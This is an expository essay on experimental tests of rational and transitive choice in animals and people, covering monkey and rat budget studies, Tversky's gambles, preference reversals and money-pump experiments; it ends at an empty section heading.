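John Kagel, Raymond Battalio, Leonard Green and their colleagues began budget experiments on animals in the 1970s. In the best known, rats had a fixed number of lever presses to spend on two drinks, root beer and Collins mix. The researchers raised the price of one drink by reducing the amount each press delivered, and gave the rat enough extra presses to get its old combination. If the rat then chose more of the drink whose price had risen, it would be inconsistent, because before the change it could have had the new combination for fewer presses than it spent. The rats generally shifted towards the other drink instead. Rats cut back much less when the price of ordinary food or water rises, but this isn't inconsistent, because they can't replace either with something else.

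*Making sense of monkey business* (Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck, 2021) points out a problem with comparing such results to those from people. Researchers can't explain a budget to a rat, so they let it choose many times until its behaviour settles, and then test its average purchase. People usually make one choice from each budget, and the test includes every choice.

Average choices can be consistent even when the individual choices contradict each other. Suppose the shopper from the example buys 4 apples and 2 rolls on half of all Mondays, and 1 apple and 8 rolls on the other half. On half of all Tuesdays the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 rolls, and on the other half 8 apples and 1 roll. The average Monday basket is 2.5 apples and 5 rolls, and the average Tuesday basket is 5 apples and 2.5 rolls. The average Tuesday basket would have cost 12.5 coins on Monday, more than the shopper had.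 The averages are therefore consistent, even though half the Monday baskets contradict half the Tuesday baskets.

Allen and colleagues found this pattern in data from an earlier experiment by Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos, in which three capuchin monkeys traded tokens for apple slices and either grapes or gelatin cubes. When each piece of food cost one token, one monkey had 12 tokens and bought an average of 5.6 apple slices and 6.4 pieces of the other food. When a token bought two apple slices, the same monkey had 10 tokens and bought an average of 13.9 slices and 3.1 pieces of the other food. All three monkeys were consistent on average, but two contradicted themselves in individual choices.

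The test of individual choices is very hard to pass when there are many choices, because a single contradictory pair is enough to fail. The monkey in the example made 11 choices at one set of prices and 14 at the other, which gives 154 pairs. The monkey that passed had only 60. All three monkeys' choices also fit a mixture of consistent rankings.

### Macaques and juice

Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, studied individual animals in much more detail. Two rhesus macaques chose between pairs of drinks on a touch screen, where the heights of two bars showed the amount of each liquid in a pair. There were no prices. The researchers kept one pair fixed, added 0.1 ml of one liquid to the other pair, and adjusted the amount of that pair's second liquid until the monkey chose each pair half the time. Over several months they found 921 such points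 of indifference. The points can be joined into curves, and a monkey should be equally happy with any pair on the same curve.

These curves did not cross, as expected if the monkeys were maximizing utility. One monkey gave up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice for an extra 0.1 ml of grape juice. Curves fitted to some of the points predicted others to within a few hundredths of a millilitre. After drinking at least 100 ml of grape juice, the monkeys gave up less blackcurrant juice for more grape juice, an ordinary case of choice depending on the animal's state.

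The researchers also tested transitivity on chains of pairs from lower to higher curves. In six tests, the better pair always contained less of one liquid, so a monkey that looked only at that liquid would have failed. The monkeys chose against the transitive ranking on 0–13% of trials. In another 41 tests, the better pair contained more of both liquids, and the monkeys chose against the ranking on 0–6.25% of trials. Even in these tests, they took the worse of two neighbouring pairs on up to 21% of trials. Because the worse pair had less of both liquids, these choices look like lapses of attention or failures to tell similar amounts apart, rather than signs of a cyclic preference.

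The macaques' preferences also held when the number of options changed. *Smarter than humans* (Schultz, Stauffer and colleagues, 2021) describes a later experiment in which a monkey's favourite among three pairs remained its favourite when the researchers removed one of the others. This test is less strict than the constant-ratio test used on hummingbirds. The hummingbirds would have passed the macaques' test too, because they visited the large flower most often both with and without the decoy.

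Wolfram Schultz's group then tested continuity and independence, the conditions on gambles that expected utility theory adds to completeness and transitivity. In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021) found that macaques satisfied continuity. The monkeys valued some mixture of a better and a worse gamble as much as a gamble ranked between them.

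The monkeys did less well on independence. Suppose a monkey prefers a certain 0.4 ml of juice to an 80% chance of 0.6 ml. Under independence, it should also prefer a 25% chance of 0.4 ml to a 20% chance of 0.6 ml, because both chances have been divided by four. People often switch to the larger prize in choices like these. *Risky choice* reports thousands of such choices by three macaques, which rarely switched outright but often changed how strongly they preferred one gamble. These changes were about as frequent and as large as those in people.

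A change in the strength of a monkey's preference doesn't alone prove that the monkey violates independence. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, which makes the choice harder. On a standard model of noisy choice, a monkey that took the better option 73% of the time would now take it only 56% of the time, even if it ranked gambles as expected utility theory requires. Stronger evidence of a violation is that a model in which monkeys distort probabilities fitted the choices better than models based on expected utility.

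### Why monkeys seem more rational than people

Schultz and colleagues report that economists often ask why monkeys can choose rationally when people find it so difficult. In another of their examples, a monkey chooses between a small amount of juice for certain and a gamble that gives the same small amount half the time and a larger amount otherwise. The gamble is never worse and is sometimes better. Monkeys mostly take it, but they mostly refuse it when the certain amount is larger, so they aren't just fond of gambling. People often choose an option that is never better and sometimes worse, at least when the problem is more complicated.

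The researchers don't think monkeys are smarter than people. Their monkeys make tens of thousands of choices over weeks or months, always in the same surroundings and between a few simple options whose rewards they know from daily experience. People in experiments make far fewer choices, in more complex tasks, and often don't know the range of possible rewards. The researchers draw on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that agents choose well within the limits of their information, abilities and time. A well-trained monkey in a simple task rarely reaches those limits, and people with similar training in a simple task might do equally well.

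This explanation is plausible, and researchers can test it by giving both species the same task. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* adapted the macaques' task for people, who chose between pairs of milkshakes delivered directly into their mouths. Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, compared violations of independence in the two species' choices between gambles and found the choices similar. So at least some of the apparent difference between monkeys and people probably comes from differences between the experiments.

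Training doesn't seem to remove every inconsistency, though. *Risky choice* suggests that the macaques may have rarely switched outright because of their long experience, but their preferences still changed gradually, by as much as people's did. If experience is the reason, the macaques' consistency is weak evidence of how they would choose outside the laboratory, as Schultz and colleagues acknowledge.

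### Children and supermarket shoppers

William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry (2001) designed the strict set of 11 budgets for children, who chose between combinations of snacks and drinks. About a quarter of the seven-year-olds made no contradictory choices, compared with about 60% of the eleven-year-olds and only slightly more of the undergraduates. Even the youngest children did better than random choosers. The children had no practice, unlike the macaques, and each child faced all the budgets, unlike the worms. Economists have since used the efficiency index to compare adults, including members of Dutch households whose wealth they also knew.

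Supermarket records show what people buy with their own money, but the researcher no longer controls the prices or the budget. Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum (2011) used records of households' food purchases to calculate how much money a trader could have extracted from them by exploiting their inconsistent choices. They found many inconsistencies, but most would have yielded little money. After allowing for errors in the data, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that the households were rational.

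How much a trader could extract depends on prices as well as preferences. Suppose the shopper from the example buys the same two baskets, but the more expensive food costs only 1.1 coins when the cheaper one costs 1. The purchases still contradict each other, but the trader now makes only 0.4 coins out of 12.8, or 3% of spending instead of 20%. A small loss in a supermarket may therefore mean that prices didn't vary enough to make inconsistency expensive. Many households also include several people, and food bought last week affects what they need this week, so some of the contradictions may not reflect anyone's preferences.

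### The money pump as a measure of irrationality

Echenique and his colleagues took the average amount a trader could make from each contradictory cycle of purchases. Lanier and colleagues instead calculate the most she could make from the whole record. Write p(t) for the prices on day t and x(t) for the basket the shopper buys that day. The trader sells the shopper each day's basket at that day's prices, but she can buy the same baskets in any other order, getting basket x(s(t)) on day t. Her profit is

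Σ p(t) · (x(t) − x(s(t)))

and the total money pump is the largest profit that any order gives. In the example it is 4 coins.

The researchers prove that this amount equals two other measures of irrationality. One is how much the shopper overspent to reach the total utility they got. The other is how much utility the shopper wasted, if we measure utility in coins and subtract the price of each basket. Both depend on the shopper's utility function, which we don't know, so the researchers use whichever function makes the shopper look least irrational. The shopper in the example therefore overspent by at least 4 coins, whatever they want from apples and rolls. This means the money pump amount is meaningful even if no trader ever exploits the shopper.

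However, the total money pump also counts some behaviour that the revealed preference test allows. Suppose someone buys two loaves at 1 coin each just before payday, and four loaves at 2 coins each just after. These purchases don't contradict each other, since the shopper had more money the second time. But a trader could buy two extra loaves in the cheap week and sell them to the shopper in the expensive week for a profit of 2 coins. The measure counts those 2 coins as waste, which is right only if the shopper could have moved spending from one week to the other. A household with no savings or no freezer may not have been able to do that.

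Over a long enough period, the trader can make as much per day by knowing only how often each set of prices and each basket occurs as she could by foreseeing every purchase. This weakens the objection that nobody knows a shopper well enough to exploit them, although the trader must still be able to store the goods and trade at market prices.

Lanier and colleagues also show that consistent preferences can produce inconsistent purchases when shoppers are wrong about prices. If the shopper in the example had mixed up Monday's and Tuesday's prices, they would have thought they were buying more of the cheaper food each day, so their choices would make sense. They would still pay 20 coins for what could have cost 16, but they could avoid this by reading the price labels. When shoppers rely on out-of-date prices that follow the same overall pattern as the real ones, the researchers can recover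 the true utility function from enough purchases.

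## Laboratory tests of transitivity in people

Supermarket records describe whole households. To test whether a single person's preferences can form a cycle, psychologists have mostly asked people to choose between two simple gambles at a time.

### Tversky's five gambles

The standard evidence that they can comes from Amos Tversky. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles that each pay either a prize or nothing:

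| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 33% | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 38% | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 42% | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 46% | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each chance of winning as a slice of a pie chart, without numbers. The slices of neighbouring gambles differed by only one twenty-fourth of the pie, which was hard to notice, but the 25-cent difference in the prize was obvious. Suppose someone takes the gamble with the better chance if the chances differ by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise takes the larger prize. This person takes A over C (a difference of 9 points) and C over E (8 points), but E over A (17 points), which is a cycle. Theorists call this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. Someone using it compares one attribute before the other, much as we compare first letters before second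 letters when alphabetizing, and ignores small differences.

Tversky pretested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices were most intransitive for his main experiment. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) report in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that four of the eight then showed the cycle among A, C and E. Selecting people this way is a sensible way to show that cycles exist, but it can't show how common they are.

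In a supplementary study, Tversky tested 36 people without preselecting them and classed 13 (36%) as intransitive. His criterion was lenient, since a person only had to take the larger prize in at least three quarters of the choices between neighbours and prefer E to A. Three other teams repeated the experiment between 1977 and 1987. Two found that about a third of their participants met this criterion, and the other, using a different analysis, put the share at half or more.

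### Could their rankings have been changing?

Tversky's statistical analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true ranking. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed his data with a test that did, and concluded that they were compatible with transitivity. But in 2006 Iverson and two other colleagues used a Bayesian analysis of the same data and found violations of weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later published theories of risky choice in which preferences are transitive.

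Even a clear violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't prove that a person's preferences are intransitive, because a mixture of transitive rankings can produce one. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober therefore used the mixture model to reconsider Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Mixtures of transitive rankings fit most of the data. In their view, anyone who claims that an individual is intransitive needs "evidence beyond a reasonable doubt".

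Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist at California State University, Fullerton, objects that this test can miss real cycles. A woman might have Tversky's cycle on half of all days and rank the gambles E, C, A on the other half. She would take A over C half the time, C over E half the time, and E over A always. A man could have the same proportions without ever having cyclic preferences, by ranking the gambles C, E, A on half of all days and E, A, C on the other half. Any test that uses only the proportions must give both people the same result, and both pass the triangle inequality.

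The two people do differ in which choices each makes on the same day. She makes all three cyclic choices on half of all days, while he does so only by mistake. An experimenter can therefore learn more by recording each person's whole pattern of choices in a session than by averaging the choices for each pair of options separately.

### Separating slips from preferences

Birnbaum's own method, the true-and-error model, uses these patterns. The experimenter asks each question twice in the same session, with other questions in between and the positions of the two gambles swapped. The model assumes that a person's true preference stays the same throughout the session, so anyone who answers differently the second time must have made an error on one of the two answers.

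If the chance of a slip on a question is e, the chance of giving two different answers is 2e(1 − e). For example, if 32% of people give different answers, e is 0.2. The next step is to find p, the share of people who truly prefer the first gamble. Those who choose it both times either prefer it and didn't slip, or prefer the other gamble and slipped twice:

Share choosing it twice = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

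If the error rate e is 0.2 and 34% of people choose the first gamble on both occasions, then half of all people truly prefer it. If only 4% choose it on both occasions, then nobody truly prefers it, even though 20% choose it on any one occasion.

Three gambles make three pairs and eight possible patterns of choice, two of which are cycles. People with transitive preferences can choose in a cycle by mistake, but they rarely repeat the same cycle. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) gives the example of 220 people who all have the same transitive ranking and choose against it by mistake 10% of the time. Because a single mistake can create a cycle, about 20 of them would choose in a cycle the first time they went through the three pairs, but only one or two would repeat it the second time. If many more people repeat a cycle, some of them probably have cyclic preferences.

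In Regenwetter's mixture model, a changed answer can reflect a changed preference. Birnbaum's true-and-error model assumes that preferences stay fixed within a session, so it counts any change of answer in that time as an error, even if the person really did change their mind every few minutes. That assumption seems reasonable for a session of 20 minutes.

### What the repeated choices showed

Birnbaum and Gutierrez offered Tversky's gambles to about 1,400 people and used the model to estimate how many had a true cycle among A, C and E:

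| Display | People | Estimated share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, prizes up to $5 | 417 | 5% |
| Numbers, prizes up to $500 | 327 | 1% |
| Pie charts with numbers | 300 | 1–2% |
| Pie charts only | 361 | 6% |

Most people ranked the gambles by their chance of winning, with E first and A last. This is strong evidence against the "priority heuristic", a theory of risky choice that predicts most people's choices will follow Tversky's cycle.

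The estimates could be too low because they cover only one trio. Someone who overlooks a difference of one twenty-fourth of a pie but notices a difference of two twenty-fourths would take A over B, B over C, and C over A, yet still rank A, C and E consistently. This made little difference to the estimates when people saw numbers. Only 18 of the 417 people in the first group took the larger prize in every pair of neighbours, leaving aside pairs on which they contradicted themselves, and 12 of the 18 ranked all five gambles by prize. But 27% of the people recruited online who saw only pie charts met Tversky's lenient criterion, which isn't far below his 36%. Some of them probably met it through slips, so the true share for pie charts may lie somewhere between 6% and 27%.

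Even the people who seemed intransitive may not have been following Tversky's rule. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suggest that these people saw similar slices as equal and otherwise weighed chances against prizes in the usual way. To test this, they offered students a choice between a 5% chance of $7.25, otherwise $1.25, and a 5% chance of $4.25, otherwise $3.25. They also offered a choice with the same prizes but a 95% chance of each gamble's larger prize. A person who considers one attribute at a time would ignore the chance, which is the same for both gambles, and would take the riskier gamble in both choices or the safer one in both. Of the 37 students who met Tversky's criterion, 26 instead took the safer gamble at 5% and the riskier one at 95% both times they faced each choice.

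The dispute isn't over. *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, by Ranyard and Taylor, describes a model that adds up differences on each attribute, much like the point-counting that could explain the jays' choices. The model allows both transitive and intransitive preferences, and Ranyard and Taylor have fitted it to six replications of Tversky's experiment. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares explanations in which people weigh one attribute against another with those in which they don't.

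Other researchers have looked for cycles with different causes. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, asked 100 people to choose between urns of 100 tickets, from which they would draw one:

| Urn | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Good | 90 worth $96, 5 worth $14, 5 worth $12 |
| Middle | 90 worth $96, 10 worth $12 |
| Poor | 85 worth $96, 5 worth $90, 10 worth $12 |

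The good urn dominates the middle one, and the middle urn dominates the poor one. One urn dominates another if it is at least as good ticket for ticket and sometimes better. Yet people picked the poor urn over the good one in 64% of first choices between the two. If people noticed dominance only in the two easier comparisons, they would prefer good to middle, middle to poor, and poor to good.

In the model's estimates, 8% of people had this cycle in the first block of trials and none had it in the last. The researchers concluded that the data were compatible with everyone being transitive. An estimated 57% of people began with the ranking poor, good, middle, which is transitive even though it puts the worst urn first. With practice, the correct ranking became the most common. Such learning is also a problem for the mixture model, whose usual statistical tests assume that successive choices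 are independent and that their probabilities stay the same.

The 2023 study tested 220 people on gambles for which other researchers had reported many cycles. In one trio, the prize depended on which of three equally likely colours of marble was drawn. For the three colours in order, the gambles paid $15, $15 and $3; $10, $10 and $10; and $27, $5 and $5. Each gamble beats one of the others on two of the three colours, so anyone who counts winning colours will choose in a cycle, like the ants that compared nests on three criteria. Birnbaum estimated that 3% of preference patterns were cyclic, compared with 18% in the original experiment and 14% in an earlier one of his own. He doesn't know why the share fell, but notes that his earlier experiment had only 22 participants and ran for many more sessions, during which some of the cycles emerged.

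### Cycles from regret

Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, gives people a better reason to have cyclic preferences. It assumes that we compare what we got with what we would have got from the other option, and that large differences matter more than in proportion to their size. As an illustration, suppose a marble is equally likely to be red, white or blue:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
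|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $30 | $0 | $0 |
| Good chance | $16 | $16 | $0 |
| Sure thing | $10 | $10 | $10 |

Suppose also that regret is proportional to the square of the difference. The good chance beats the long shot because its $16 advantage on white counts for 256, while the long shot's $14 advantage on red counts for 196. The long shot beats the sure thing by 400 to 200, and the sure thing beats the good chance by 100 to 72. These preferences form a cycle, although each comes from the same concern about regret.

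In 1991 Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden reported that people showed the predicted regret cycle more often than the opposite cycle. They reasoned that random mistakes should produce both equally often. But Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti showed in 1993 that mistakes can favour one cycle. If people truly rank the good chance first, the long shot second and the sure thing third, one mistake can produce the regret cycle, while the opposite cycle requires two. With mistakes on 10% of choices, the regret cycle would appear 8.1% of the time and the opposite cycle 0.9% of the time, even though everyone's true preferences are transitive.

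Later experiments that repeated each choice found few cycles of either kind. *Testing transitivity in choice under risk* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2010) tested 289 people on similar gambles, and hardly anyone repeated a cycle. It didn't directly test regret theory, because it described each gamble only by its probabilities, so people couldn't tell what they would have won from the other gamble. The 2023 study is a better test, because one marble determined the results of both gambles and the instructions drew attention to the differences. It estimated that about 2% of preference patterns were regret cycles.

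People sometimes choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) attributes these reversals mainly to how people price bets, especially those with a small chance of a large prize, rather than to intransitivity.

### When people can decline to choose

Some cycles may arise because experimenters force people to choose between options they can't compare. Thomas Dohmen and Georgios Gerasimou allowed for this in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (2024) by adding a button labelled "I'm not choosing now". In their experiment, 308 people in Britain and Germany chose from 15 sets of two to four lotteries, seeing each set five times without feedback. At the end, the researchers drew one of the 75 decisions at random and paid out the chosen lottery. Anyone who had put off that decision had to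 make it then and pay a fee of half a pound or half a euro.

| Behaviour within a round | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| All choices fit one strict ranking | 34% | 57.5% |
| All choices also fit expected utility | 24% | 40% |
| Violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Violated independence | 32% | 25% |
| Took a dominated lottery or declined | 7% | 3% |
| Declined at least once | 16% | 15% |

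People became more consistent simply by facing the same choices again, and their average time per decision fell from 21 seconds to 8. This supports Schultz's suggestion that experience partly explains why laboratory macaques seem so consistent. At the end, the researchers asked people which lottery they preferred in each pair where their first and last choices had differed. People named their last choice about 71% of the time, so they seem to have been discovering or forming their preferences as they went along.

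Practice did not make people less likely to decline. One pair, with awkward probabilities such as 62.5%, accounted for far more refusals than any other, and 20 people declined it all five times. Many inconsistent choices may also reflect indifference. If we treat different answers to the same question as indifference, 26% of participants were consistent across all 75 decisions. Nobody reliably chose in a strict cycle across all five rounds.

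Violations of transitivity and independence are hard to compare because each round gave people five chances to violate transitivity and only one to violate independence. Over the whole experiment, people violated transitivity in about 6% of cases and independence in about 28%. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would have violated transitivity in 25% of cases and independence in 50%. People were therefore further from random behaviour on transitivity, although the independence test included the pair they found hardest.

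### Where people are less consistent

The economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which people violate independence much more readily. One version has the same form as the macaques' choices between amounts of juice. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that

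u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000)

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u($3,000) > 0.2 × u($4,000)

The second choice implies the opposite, so no utility function can explain both, however cautious the person is.

This inconsistency could also cost money. Suppose someone with these preferences has a ticket that gives a 25% chance of $3,000. A trader offers to change the prize to an 80% chance of $4,000 if the person pays a dollar. The person accepts because the ticket would then give a 20% chance of $4,000 overall. If the ticket wins, the person faces the first choice and pays another dollar to have the certain $3,000 back. They have then paid two dollars to end up with the original prize. If the ticket loses, they have paid one dollar for nothing. As with the simple money pump, this works only if the person doesn't plan ahead.

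Birnbaum compares violations of transitivity to friction in a physics laboratory, real but too small to build a general theory on. By contrast, he regards the Allais choices as common and persistent across methods. People usually, but not always, respect dominance when it is easy to see. In the 2023 study, an estimated 18% of people preferred a certain $8 to a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8. Among the 89 people who usually took the sure thing in other choices, the estimate was 45%. Birnbaum suspects that they had got used to looking for the safe option and stopped comparing the prizes.

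People's choices can also depend on how an experimenter describes the options, which psychologists call a framing effect. Birnbaum and colleagues demonstrated this by listing the tickets in the good and poor urns in a different way:

| Urn | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 90 at $96, 5 at $14, 5 at $12 | 85 at $96, 5 at $96, 5 at $14, 5 at $12 |
| Poor | 85 at $96, 5 at $90, 10 at $12 | 85 at $96, 5 at $90, 5 at $12, 5 at $12 |

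The tickets are the same in both descriptions, but the second makes it easy to compare the urns line by line. People chose the poor urn 64% of the time with the first description and 8% with the second. The poor urn is worth 40 cents less on average, so each mistake costs little. But a trader who controlled the descriptions could use the first to charge someone a few cents to swap the good urn for the poor one, then use the second to charge a few more cents to swap back.

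## Attempts to extract money from inconsistent people

The stories of the trader who charges a few cents to swap one urn for another, the dean with his three contracts, and the trader who takes the agent's ten coins are imaginary, but they suggest that anyone with inconsistent preferences would be easy to exploit. A few experimenters have tried to take money from real people in this way. They mostly used preference reversals, because these are common and cycles among three gambles are rare. In a preference reversal, a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down.

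### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had noticed that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the chances of winning, while their prices depended mostly on the prizes. In 1971 they reported experiments with pairs of bets designed to make choices and prices disagree. One pair, which other researchers later reused, was:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Otherwise | Average result |
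|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (for probability) | 35 in 36 | $4.00 | lose $1.00 | $3.86 |
| D (for dollars) | 11 in 36 | $16.00 | lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people chose P but put a higher price on D. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that this happens because people pricing D start from the $16 prize and don't lower it enough for the chance of losing. The price of P starts from $4 and needs hardly any adjustment.

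Experimenters usually ask a person for the lowest price at which they would sell a bet, then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at or above that price, the person sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, they play the bet. This rewards honesty, because someone who would accept $4 but asks for $6 can't raise the offer, and if the offer is $5, they miss a sale they would have liked.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) moved the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it with a computer and a roulette wheel. The 44 players who finished a game, including at least seven dealers, gambled their own money, mostly at 5 or 10 cents a chip. They priced bet D higher 81% of the time when they had chosen bet P, but priced P higher only 10% of the time when they had chosen D.

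The casino players also faced bets with the wins and losses swapped, so that D now threatened a large loss. Of those who chose D over P, 76% offered to pay more to get rid of D than to get rid of P. This counts against the idea that people overprice D because they enjoy playing and don't want to sell, since that enjoyment would have made them offer less to avoid D.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding, at least as it applied to economics. They suspected that people had answered carelessly because little was at stake, so they let one group play for real money and paid another a flat $7. Reversals persisted in both. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews these experiments, and his figures, together with those from the casino, give the share of all pairs on which choices and prices disagreed:

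| Experiment | Chose P, priced D higher | Chose D, priced P higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, imaginary money, selling prices | 43% | 3% | 46% |
| 1971, imaginary money, buying prices | 27% | 13% | 40% |
| 1971, points exchanged for money | 32% | 5% | 37% |
| Las Vegas, favourable bets | 38% | 5% | 43% |
| Grether and Plott, flat fee | 29% | 6% | 35% |
| Grether and Plott, real money | 26% | 8% | 35% |

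Among people who chose P, the reversal rate rose from 56% to 70% with real money, so Grether and Plott reported that real money made reversals more frequent. But as Braga points out, fewer people chose P when the money was real, and the share of all pairs with this reversal fell slightly. Either kind of reversal allows a money pump, so a trader would care most about the share of pairs with any reversal, which was more than a third in every experiment.

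Some of these inconsistent choices must be errors. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalysed existing data and found that when incentives actually reward honest answers, a model of stable preferences with errors fits as well as any model could. A trader can profit once from an error, but can keep taking money only if the inconsistency persists.

### Running the pump

Suppose someone prices bet P at 4 and bet D at 6 but would choose P over D. A trader sells them D for 6, swaps it for P, and buys P back for 4. The person again has neither bet and is 2 poorer.

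Lichtenstein tried this argument on a male student in a recorded interview that she and Slovic transcribed. He had chosen a 35 in 36 chance of 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 points all three times. He had also priced the safer bet at 400 each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When she pointed out the conflict, he said it showed that his reasoning wasn't so good, but that he had "no qualms". She then talked him through the trades, in which he would pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safer bet, and sell that for 401.

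"I'm losing money," he said, before she had finished. He agreed that he was 149 points down, that she could repeat the trick indefinitely, and that his answers were inconsistent. He said he might change something, but he rejected each change she raised. He thought 399 points was too low a price for the long shot, and he would still rather play the safer bet.

The interview is weak evidence that anyone could have repeatedly taken points from him, though it is famous because he wouldn't give up his inconsistency. No points changed hands, he saw the loss within one round, and Lichtenstein didn't ask him to repeat it. His inconsistency also came partly from an arithmetic mistake. He valued the long shot at about 550 points by taking a third of 1,600, which leaves out the two-in-three chance of losing 150. The long shot was worth about 385 points on average, as was the safer bet.

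Another result suggests that people might not trade at the prices they state. When Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman studied the causes of reversals, they had people choose between each bet and a sum of money. Braga reports the results for 620 reversals in which the sum lay between the person's two prices, such as a sum of 5 when they had priced P at 4 and D at 6. In 84% of these cases the person preferred the sum to D, even though they had priced D above it. Someone who would rather have 5 than D presumably wouldn't pay a trader 6 for D. Only 10% of the cases formed a cycle, in which the person chose P over D, D over the money, and the money over P.

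Experimenters avoided this problem by making the stated prices binding. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, had people choose from six pairs of bets and price all twelve. They told one group that the experimenter could make any transaction that fitted their answers, without mentioning a pump. Once these people had answered everything, the experimenter took them through one round of the pump for each reversal, with real money from a $7 stake. Then everyone repeated the whole task. Braga gives these averages:

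| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Price gap per reversal, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Each round of the pump cost a person the price gap, so two average reversals in the first run would have cost $6.54 of the $7. After the pump, people made a third fewer reversals and the gaps nearly halved. Without the pump, the number of reversals fell by 11% and the gaps by 29%, so practice alone accounts for some of the improvement.

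Braga concludes that being exploited made people less inconsistent. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, say that in the same experiment the pump cut the average cost of a reversal by 39% but didn't make reversals rarer. Their figure matches a comparison between the two groups over both runs combined, whereas Braga compares each group's second run with its first. Braga's comparison seems better suited to measuring learning, because nobody had lost money to the pump before the end of the first run. But the pumped group began with more reversals, so part of the fall in its reversals may be chance.

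Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, tested the money pump on its own. Participants saw one pair of bets at a time, said which they preferred, and named a fair price for each, knowing they would have to make any trade that fitted their answers. If the answers conflicted, the experimenters immediately put them through the pump for real money, then asked about the same pair again, repeating this until the answers were consistent.

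Of 83 people, 29 reversed on the first pair, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds. Five of them reversed on the second pair, and none did on the third. So it was easy to take money from about a third of these people, but only briefly. At a profit of 2 coins a round, a trader who approached all 83 would have earned about 1.2 coins per person on the first pair and almost nothing afterwards.

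### What people learned from losing

Chu and Chu's participants became consistent on bets that nobody had yet exploited, so they had learned more than how to correct one pair of prices. *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) tested how far such learning extends. According to Arkes and colleagues, reversals in that experiment fell from a third of responses at first to a sixth after three rounds of pumping and less than 5% after nine. Participants also became more consistent about hypothetical lotteries, where they had nothing to lose, and about lotteries with prizes such as seeing a grizzly bear.

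They did so mainly by lowering their prices for D, not by changing their choices. They may have learned to value consistency, or they may have learned a narrower rule, such as not to ask so much for a long shot. A later experiment by Cherry and Shogren favours the narrower rule, at least in part. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that people who had been through the pump afterwards put lower values on unlikely prizes, even when there was no second bet to be consistent with. Hypothetical examples of the pump had the same effect as real losses.

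A better test would be to extract money from people through their preference reversals, then give them Allais's choices or the same gamble described in two ways. If they had learned to value consistency in general, they should be more consistent on those too. So far, the tests of whether this learning carries over have all concerned the pricing of lotteries.

People learn the lesson much less reliably in ordinary markets. Suppose a bet is worth 4 to its owner, who asks 6 for it. If the market price is 3, the owner is right not to sell, and if it is 7, the owner sells at 7 and loses nothing by asking too much. If the price is between 4 and 6, the owner misses a profitable sale, which is easy to overlook. The economist Glenn Harrison estimated that inconsistent answers in his repetition of Grether and Plott's experiment cost people 0.6 cents per decision, partly because each decision had only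 one chance in 18 of counting. Braga shows that the true cost could be several times higher, but it would still be tiny compared with the $3.27 that people lost on an average reversal in Berg and colleagues' money pump.

Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets without a money pump. The gap between what people would pay for a lottery and what they would accept to sell it shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not fade. An earlier experiment by Cox and Grether had found fewer reversals after five auctions. Loomes and colleagues suggest that people who were unsure what a bet was worth may have moved their asking prices towards the last market price. The second-lowest asking price set the market price in those auctions, so the market price was below what most sellers asked. D has the wider range of believable prices, so its asking price had further to fall. People could have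 become more consistent this way without noticing their earlier inconsistency.

### Why pumps are rare outside the laboratory

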